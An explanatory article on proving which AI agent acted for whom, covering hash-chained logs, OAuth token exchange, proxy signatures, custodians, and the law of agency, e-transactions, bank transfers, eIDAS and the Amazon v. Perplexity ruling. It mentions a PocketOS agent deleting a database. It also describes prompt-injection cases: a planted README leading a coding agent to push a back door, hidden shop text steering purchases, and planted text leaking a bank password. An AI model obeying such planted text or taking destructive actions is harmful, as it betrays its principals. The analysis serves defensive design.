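*h*₅ = H(*h*₄, entry 5)

Changing entry 5 changes *h*₅ and every later hash. The keeper could recompute them all, so he should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, say every hour. The outsider can then detect any change to an older entry, but can't tell from the hashes whether an entry was true when the keeper wrote it, or whether he recorded everything.

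### A password or token that hides the agent

If the developer gives her agent her bank password, the bank's log will show that she logged in and paid £4,000 whether the payment was made by her, the agent, or somebody who found the password in the agent's conversation history. The bank can't prove which of them paid, and she can't prove that it wasn't her. A dishonest principal can therefore blame her agent for a purchase she regrets, while an honest one is left without a defence.

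Some tokens create the same confusion without a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way for a program to swap one token for another. The program sends an authorization server a subject token, which identifies the user, and can add an actor token, which identifies whoever is acting for her. The server can then issue one of two kinds of token:

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
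|---|---|---|
| Whom the new token identifies | The user | The user and the agent |
| What the target service can record | "The developer pushed" | "The coding agent pushed for the developer" |
| Does the request need an actor token? | No | Yes |

An impersonation token makes the agent "indistinguishable" from the user to the service that receives it. The token is still safer than a password, because the server that issues it can limit its permissions and lifetime or allow only one use. That server may also log which program asked for the token, and the log could later show that the agent was involved. But the standard doesn't require anybody to know that impersonation is taking place.

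A delegation token names the user in a field called `sub` (subject) and the agent in a field called `act` (actor), so the records can distinguish the two. But if the token is a bearer token, a thief who copies it will appear in the log as the agent. Jones and colleagues leave it to each deployment whether to tie tokens to a key. They also warn that if a server doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

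The agent doesn't have to hold any of these tokens. In May 2026, the software company Red Hat demonstrated a system in which the surrounding infrastructure, not the agents, carries the tokens and checks permissions.

### The key that the shopper kept

In the certificate method of 2002, the shopper generates her agent's key herself, so she can keep a copy. Borselius and colleagues report a problem that Bruno Crispo and Bruce Christianson had pointed out:

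1. The shopper sends her agent, with its key, to the airline's computer.
2. She uses her copy of the key to sign a purchase.
3. She changes her mind and denies that she made it.
4. She claims that the airline's computer must have misused the agent's key.

The signature is valid, but either she or the airline could have made it. The airline could also sign a purchase with the agent's key and falsely claim that she did it.

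A seller who only wants to know whether the principal is committed might not care who signed. If the principal signed, she made the purchase herself, and if the agent signed within her rules, she authorized it. The dispute over who signed matters because she may escape the commitment, or recover the money from the airline, by claiming that the airline abused the key.

Borselius and colleagues suggest that the computer running the agent should add the time and its own signature to everything the agent signs. If the seller requires both signatures, the shopper can't complete a purchase with the agent's key alone. The second signature doesn't prove that the computer ran the agent honestly, but a dishonest host would have to identify itself to complete a purchase. Borselius and colleagues claim only that this makes the threat much less serious.

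Researchers on proxy signatures faced the same difficulty, because in the basic construction the user calculates the agent's key and therefore knows it. *Secure mobile agent using strong non-designated proxy signature* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2001) instead uses signatures that represent both the customer and the server that runs her agent. Lee, Kim and Kim wanted these signatures to have five properties, most of which correspond to conditions for attribution.

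| Property | What it requires | Related condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong unforgeability | Only the proxy signer can make its signatures, and even the user can't | Nobody else could have produced the evidence |
| Verifiability | The signature convinces a recipient that the user agreed to the message | An identifiable grant |
| Strong identifiability | Anyone can find out who the proxy signer was | Records that distinguish agent from principal |
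| Strong undeniability | The proxy signer can't later deny its signature | Nobody else could have produced the evidence |
| Prevention of misuse | The proxy signer can't use its key for purposes the user didn't permit | An act within the grant's terms |

The list doesn't cover whether the grant was still in force or whether the user could know what she was granting.

Other researchers later reported attacks on this scheme and concluded that it lacked strong unforgeability. A simplified design shows how a signature that seems to need two keys may need only one. The user has a private key *s* and a public key *v* = *g*ˢ, and the server has *a* and *w* = *g*ᵃ, with all calculations mod *p* as before. The user picks *r*, computes *T* = *g*ʳ, and hashes *T* and her warrant to get *h*. She sends the server σ = *sh* + *r*, and the server signs with σ + *a*. Recipients check the server's signatures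 with the public key *v*ʰ × *T* × *w*.

A dishonest user can pick a number *c* and set *T* = *g*ᶜ ÷ *w*. The *w* cancels, and the public key becomes *v*ʰ × *g*ᶜ, which is *g* raised to the power *sh* + *c*. She knows *s*, *h* and *c*, so she can sign as the server without learning *a*. This cancellation can't happen when the recipient checks two ordinary signatures separately, which is another reason to prefer certificates with a signature from the host.

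The host of an AI agent could also generate the agent's key and send the principal only the public half to certify. The principal would then have no copy of the private half with which to imitate the agent, but the host could still do so.

### A custodian that lies

A custodian can misuse its position the way a dishonest host can. It could push the back door itself and write in its log that the agent asked for it. GitHub would record the developer's token in either case.

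Signed approvals for single operations make this lie harder to tell. In SUDP, the custodian can keep the description of each operation, the random number and the developer's signature. If everyone agrees beforehand that the custodian is responsible for any push without a matching signature, it can't blame the developer or the agent for such a push, because it can't forge the developer's signature.

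This works only with two further precautions. Somebody other than the custodian must have a record of the developer's public key, or the custodian could generate a key pair and claim it was the developer's. The developer must also not have a copy of the GitHub token, or she could push the code herself and then accuse the custodian of acting without approval, which is the same trick as the shopper's. GitHub could prevent this by issuing a separate token directly to the custodian.

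Cryptographers have a formal way to describe what this arrangement achieves. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, define accountability for systems that depend on partly trusted parties, such as notaries and election authorities. Their definition uses a judge, a procedure that examines the evidence and decides whom to blame. The judge must meet two requirements:

- It must not blame anyone who followed the protocol, except with negligible probability.
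- If the protocol fails to achieve its goal because somebody misbehaved, it must blame somebody who did.

A judge can blame one party or conclude only that at least one of several parties misbehaved. With a shared password, the judge may be able to conclude only that the developer, her agent or somebody else who had the password was at fault, which is little use to the bank. With signed approvals and both precautions, the judge can blame the custodian alone for a push that the developer never approved.

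Küsters and colleagues also prove that verifiability, the ability to check that a protocol achieved its goal, is a restricted form of accountability. A customer who compares GitHub's log with the approvals may discover that a push was unauthorized without learning who made it. When Küsters and colleagues applied their definitions to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, they found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable in practice. Arrangements for AI agents that nobody has analysed in this way may well contain similar flaws.

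Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, describe accountability as a way to obtain undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. A log that only the custodian writes does not provide such proof. It may still be worth having, because security protocols can achieve little unless at least some participants are trusted, as Morio and Künnemann (2020) observe in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*. They want that trust to be justified, or at least open to examination, and expect parties to behave better if they may have to answer for their acts. That incentive applies to the company that runs the custodian, but much less clearly to a language model.

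Standing grants weaken the evidence again. If the developer has approved all pushes to `fix` until 18:00, the custodian can invent a request from the agent and carry it out, and the developer's signature will cover it. The judge can't tell whether the agent or the custodian was responsible, which makes the agent harder to defend against a false accusation. A signature from the agent on each request would settle this, but the agent would then need a secret of its own, which could be stolen. Alternatively, a component that the custodian can't control could log the agent's requests as they leave the sandbox.

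### An agent that an attacker misled

Now suppose the custodian was honest, and the agent pushed the back door because of lines a stranger had planted in the README. The developer had signed a grant for pushes to `fix`, the grant was still valid, and every log is intact. All seven conditions can hold even though she didn't want the back door or know about it.

The evidence shows that the agent made the push and that the developer had authorized pushes of this kind, but not that she chose this one. The formal definition of accountability doesn't help here if the protocol's only goal was to keep the agent within its grant. An attacker can control an agent that obeys every rule of the protocol, so the judge has no violation to blame anyone for.

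If a planted README were enough to stop the push being attributed to the developer, a principal who regretted a purchase could plant a few lines for her own agent to read and claim that a stranger had misled it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists an owner's denial of responsibility for an agent's acts among the threats that an identity system should address. It proposes linking each agent to a person through a time-limited grant, combined with measurements of the agent's behaviour and a hash of its model. The hash could reveal that somebody had replaced the model, but not that the model had read a planted README. The measurements might reveal a lasting change in behaviour, but probably not a single bad push.

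The opposite rule would also be unfair in some cases. A shop could hide text on its website that tells agents to choose the most expensive seat within their limits. The shop would then have excellent evidence for the sale, because the shopper did authorize seats up to £200. To object, she would have to show what her agent had read.

She therefore needs a log of the agent's inputs as well as its requests, stored where the agent can't change it. The agent's explanation, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", isn't a good substitute. Even a complete log shows only that the agent read the planted lines before it acted. An investigator could test whether the lines caused the act by running the same model many times on the saved inputs, with and without them. If the agent pushed the back door in 40 of 50 runs with the lines and in none of 50 without them, the lines very probably caused the act.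 This test requires access to the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn by then.

An approval for one exact commit is stronger evidence against the developer than a standing grant, because she had that code in front of her. But if she couldn't reasonably have recognised the back door, the signature proves only that she approved the commit. Who should bear the loss is a legal question.

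### Agents that pass work to other agents

Suppose the developer signs a grant for her coding agent. The agent asks a helper to write tests, and the helper asks a publishing agent to push them. Each handover should leave evidence that one party passed a particular permission to the next. But the coding agent gives the helper a copy of its token, and nobody records this.

The publishing agent's signature still proves that it pushed the tests, and the helper's signed request proves that the helper asked it to. But a stranger who had stolen the token could have started the same sequence, so neither signature proves that the helper and the publishing agent were working for the developer. Better signatures at the later steps can't prove that either. An independent log of the handover could, or the developer could review the push afterwards and sign a statement accepting it.

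A delegation token can record such a chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. The user stays in `sub`, the outermost `act` names the current agent, and the nested fields name the earlier agents, with the earliest innermost. But the authorization server writes this history, and it doesn't include a signature from each earlier agent. Jones and colleagues also say that services must ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request. A service that follows the standard therefore won't refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled it two steps earlier.

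Impersonation at any step can remove even this history. Red Hat warns that if an agent calls other agents with the user's own token, the whole trail is reduced to a single identity. The next service receives a token that identifies only the user and doesn't show that any agent took part.

In Red Hat's demonstration, the system allows only what every party in the chain may do. Bob, an employee, can read finance and administration documents. His agent can read finance and engineering documents, so through it he can read only finance documents and those open to everybody. Of the five documents in the example, Bob can read three by himself and two through the agent. Even an agent that can read everything can't show Bob the personnel files, because he isn't allowed to see them.

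Red Hat's sample tokens name the agent in `sub` and the user, Alice, in `act`, which is the reverse of the standard Red Hat cites. Under that standard, the tokens mean that Alice was acting for the agent. Red Hat's own software presumably reads them correctly, but an investigator from another company could get the relationship backwards. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token. He proposes one, but his document is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

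Governments and companies increasingly want this kind of evidence. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, with contributions from AI companies, universities and government institutes. One principle, traceable identity, is that people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that grant limited permissions, expire, and can't be transferred by the agent. These are meant to let others check whom they are dealing with, attribute acts afterwards, and intervene when an agent malfunctions.

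An identifier for the agent isn't enough to show that an act was the principal's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its web requests so that a website can check that they came from the agent. That signature alone doesn't prove which user asked for the visit or what she allowed.

Requiring that an agent be unable to transfer its credentials rules out any key that the agent can read, unless the key works only on the agent's own platform. Even if a chip or a custodian holds the key, the log will record requests that the agent relays for a stranger as the agent's own.

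Short-lived helpers are even harder to trace. A system may create a helper for one subtask and delete it seconds later, leaving little time to register it and nothing to inspect afterwards. The platform that starts the helper has to give it an identity, record which agent requested the helper, and keep that record after the helper is deleted. If several companies run different parts of the chain, each has to issue identities and keep records in a form the others can read.

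## When the law treats an agent's act as the principal's

The law of agency, which predates computer passwords, determines when one person's act binds another. For example, a buyer who orders grain for a merchant can commit the merchant to pay for it without holding any secret.

### Actual and apparent authority

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when a principal shows that she wants an agent to act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees. The agent has actual authority to take an action if he reasonably believes, from what she has said or done, that she wants him to take it.

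An agent can also bind his principal without her permission. He has apparent authority if the other side reasonably believes that he is authorized, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. His own claim to be authorized isn't enough. In the terms used so far, apparent authority is a kind of power, because it can exist without a grant.

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes two cases in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that show how little the outcome depends on credentials. In the first, Recovery Express had given an e-mail address to a man who shared its office but had no position in the company. He used the address to contact a railway company, CSX, and bought old railcars. His cheque for about $115,757 bounced, and CSX sued Recovery Express. In 2006 the court ruled against CSX. An address at a company's domain shows some connection with the company,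 but if it were enough to bind the company, a night watchman with an address could sign the same contracts as the president.

In the other case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. It had told its hiring agent to promise payment only out of each recital's takings, but he promised the singers ordinary fees. The company had to honour his promise because the singers didn't know about the restriction and had no reason to suspect it. Nobody in the music business hired singers on such terms.

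So the man with a working company address couldn't bind the company, while the hiring agent bound Edison's company to terms it had forbidden. A principal who relies on limits must therefore show them to the people her agent deals with, as the shopper did by putting her rules in the agent's certificate.

### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

Only a person can be an agent under the Restatement, and "person" includes companies and governments but not computer programs. DeMott explains that the law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise finds that computer scientists' idea of an agent matches only part of the legal concept.

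The difference can make a principal's position worse. An employer may escape liability for harm that an employee causes while pursuing a purpose of their own. DeMott writes that a malfunctioning program isn't comparable to such an employee, even if nobody expected the malfunction. The user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine has malfunctioned. On this view, the PocketOS agent wasn't pursuing a purpose of its own when it deleted the database.

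Some legal scholars prefer to apply agency rules to AI systems by analogy, and others think treating the systems as tools is enough. The two approaches often lead to the same result. If a shop can see that a shopper's agent may spend at most £200, it can't reasonably believe that the shopper has agreed to pay £2,000, whether the agent is a person or a tool.

### Contracts that no person has read

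The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999 is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was the person's act, and anyone may prove this "in any manner". The proof can include how well a security procedure worked, but no particular procedure is necessary. The official comment gives three examples of a purchase order that counts as a person's act:

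- She types her own name on it.
- Her employee types her name with her permission.
- Her computer, which she has programmed to reorder stock when it runs low, sends it with her name on it.

None of these depends on who holds a key. A private key or PIN can still help prove whose act it was, especially if somebody claims a hacker intervened, and stronger security makes the proof more convincing. The other side can respond with evidence of forgery.

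Ohio's version of Section 14, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Ordinary contract law then determines what those terms are. The drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, but in their comments they anticipated software that learns from experience and left courts free to treat it as an electronic agent.

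UETA protects people less from their software's mistakes than from their own. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 10 on a shop's automated website can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to correct it, provided she acts promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods. If her own agent made the mistake, she can't use this rule and has to rely on any checking procedure she and the shop had agreed on, or on the general law of mistake.

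Zambia's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2009) provided that someone who dealt with an electronic agent was not bound by terms that no person on her side could have reviewed beforehand. A person only had to be able to review the terms, but the rule could still have raised doubts about whether a price that two AI agents agreed on within a second was binding.

The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own law. It has no force until they do. According to the text and guide from UNCITRAL (2025), as the commission is known, article 7 works as follows:

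1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, they follow it.
2. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. Nobody can escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law decides what follows from the attribution.

The guide lists factors that can help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual action. If they were using the system for someone else, agency law determines whether that person is bound.

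"Attribution" has a narrower meaning here than in the seven conditions for good evidence. UNCITRAL uses it to connect an action to a person instead of to the machine. It doesn't cover whether a message came from the developer's system, which is a matter of authentication, or whether she must pay for any harm. The customer who lost data could therefore prove that the push was the developer's act and still have to show that she was careless or had broken a contract with him.

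### Unexpected purchases

Article 8, which is optional, covers the shop that hides text telling agents to choose its most expensive seat. The shop can't rely on the purchase if the shopper could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The shop wrote the hidden text, so the second condition is easy to meet. The first is harder, because the shop could argue that a shopper with a £200 limit should have expected a £199 seat.

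If a stranger planted the text and the airline knew nothing about it, the shopper can't meet the second condition, so article 8 doesn't help her. She could still look for a remedy in the ordinary law of mistake, or try to recover the money from the stranger or from the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law leaves claims against suppliers to other law.

Courts have already applied the law of mistake to trading software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led its software to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the firm that had profited from them sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the firm's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't known that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake, so most of the judges held that the contracts stood. Their reasoning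 relied on the programs always giving the same output for the same input. It doesn't transfer easily to a language model, whose developers can't say in advance what it will do after reading a stranger's web page.

Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by settling these questions in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this kind of trade, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

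### A bank transfer that the customer didn't authorize

American law on business bank transfers comes closest to making a credential decisive. Suppose the developer's company has an account in New York. It agrees with the bank that each payment order will need a password and a one-time code, and that the bank will telephone about any order above $10,000. The bank then receives an order to pay $4,000 to somebody the company has never heard of. The password and code are correct, so the bank pays.

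New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) contains the text of section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which first asks whether the company authorized the order or is bound by it under agency law. If so, the company pays. If not, the order still counts as the company's, "whether or not authorized", when three conditions hold:

- The company and the bank had agreed to use a security procedure.
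- The procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders.
- The bank proves that it acted in good faith, did its part under the procedure, and followed any restrictions the company had set.

A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. A customer who refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one, and expressly agrees in a record to be bound by it can't later object that it was too weak.

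Even when all three conditions hold, the bank bears the loss under section 4A-203 if the company proves that the order wasn't caused, directly or indirectly, by anyone it had entrusted with payments or the security procedure. The company must also prove that the culprit didn't get into its payment systems or obtain the means of breaching the procedure from a source it controlled. Whether the company was careless makes no difference.

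| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A planted README got the agent to send the password and the secret behind the codes to a thief | The company | The thief got them from a source that the company controlled |
| A thief got them by breaking into the bank | The bank, if the company can prove it | The information came from the bank |
| The order was for $40,000 and the bank didn't telephone | The bank | The bank didn't follow the procedure |
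| The procedure was so weak that a judge finds it unreasonable | The bank, unless the company had refused a better one and agreed in a record to be bound | The bank can't rely on the procedure |

In the first row, the company pays for an order it didn't make, want or authorize. The agreed procedure determines who bears the loss, even when it misidentifies who acted.

A custodian that held the password and produced the codes would prevent the theft in the first row, but planted text might still get the agent to request a $4,000 payment that the custodian's rules allow. Although nobody would have stolen any information, the bank could argue that whoever planted the text had gained access to the company's payment system. The company would probably bear that loss too, as well as the loss if the agent paid the wrong person by itself, because in that case an employee entrusted with payments had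 set the agent to work. These are predictions from the wording, which the drafters wrote with human wrongdoers in mind.

A restriction the bank has agreed to enforce protects the company better. If the bank has agreed to pay only listed suppliers, it can't charge the company for an unauthorized payment to anyone else, however convincing the credentials were.

Most consumer transfers in the United States fall under a federal law that limits what a customer can lose to unauthorized payments. But a payment doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it and hadn't yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The wording doesn't settle how this applies to a customer who gives her password to an AI agent, because the agent isn't a person.

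### Signing with a key that somebody else keeps

European law already lets someone sign a contract with a key she never holds. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider, called a qualified trust service provider. The signer must also be able, "with a high level of confidence", to use the key under her sole control.

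Sole control concerns the use of the key, so she doesn't have to possess it. The regulation allows a qualified provider to keep the key for her in its own hardware. Under the European standard for such services, remote signing works roughly like this:

1. The provider creates the signer's key pair inside secure hardware and issues a certificate for the public key.
2. When she wants to sign a contract, software computes its hash.
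3. She proves who she is with at least two factors, such as her phone and a PIN. This produces activation data tied to her identity, her key and that hash.
4. A module inside tamper-resistant hardware checks the activation data.
5. If everything matches, the hardware signs the hash, and the signature goes into the contract.

The standard has two levels of assurance. At the lower level, the provider's ordinary server software may enforce the signer's control, so she has to trust the people who run the server. Qualified signatures need the higher level, where the protected module enforces it. An administrator then can't sign for her merely by changing the server software, and activation data for one contract won't work for another. SUDP's approval of a single push works in a similar way, but a qualified signature also has a legal status that courts across the EU must recognise.

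An AI agent can find the contract, fill it in and send it to the provider, and the signer keeps sole control if she then approves it on her phone. She can also approve a batch of documents at once, but they must all exist by then because the activation data has to cover their hashes.

It would be different if the agent held her PIN and controlled her phone, so that it could start signatures by itself. She could argue that the agent is her tool, which she signs with as she would with a pen. But an agent, unlike a pen, may follow instructions that a stranger has written in a README. If such text can get the agent to sign something, it is hard to see how she could have a high level of confidence that only she controls the key. The agent can't be the signer either, because eIDAS defines a signer as a natural person. The argument against sole control looks stronger than the argument that the agent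 is her tool, though the question doesn't seem to have reached a court.

If a signature fails this test, a court still can't refuse to consider it under eIDAS merely because it isn't a qualified electronic signature. But the signature is no longer automatically treated as equal to a handwritten one.

Companies can also use an electronic seal. The rules for advanced seals require the key to be under the company's "control" rather than its "sole control", which fits automated use better. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the company and that nobody has changed it. Whether the document also binds the company to a contract depends on other law, including national rules about who may act for a company.

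### The service's own permission

A principal can let an agent use her account, but she can't oblige the bank or shop that runs the account to deal with the agent. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's contacts from several social networks, and its users had let it send promotional messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told the company to stop, but it continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western United States held the company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, even though the users had agreed.

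The Ninth Circuit returned to the question in 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon objected, but Perplexity kept offering the service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being. The judge found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

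In August, the appeals court cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Comet browser runs on the user's own machine, and only the browser contacts Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the Assistant is a tool, not a person. At the appeal hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung had suggested instead that the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers.

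If Perplexity never accessed Amazon's computers, it needed no authorization, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the customers' permission was enough, as the district court had. Smith distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because the court there had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook. He also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly, and warned that Amazon's interpretation could make Amazon's own customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

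The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls the August ruling the first decision by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents may use online platforms for their users. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

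The ruling concerns a temporary order, and the case continues in the district court. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the ruling. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering another company's computers.

When an agent and its custodian run on the provider's machines, those machines log in to the target service with the user's credential. This arrangement fits Tung's picture of a company entering with the user's key better than Comet did. Moving the token out of the agent's reach protects the user from theft, but it may make it easier for the target service to claim that the provider accessed its computers.

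Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, which bind its customers, but it must be able to recognise an agent to enforce those restrictions. Amazon and Perplexity had argued about this because Comet didn't send the label that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had switched on the Assistant and block it.
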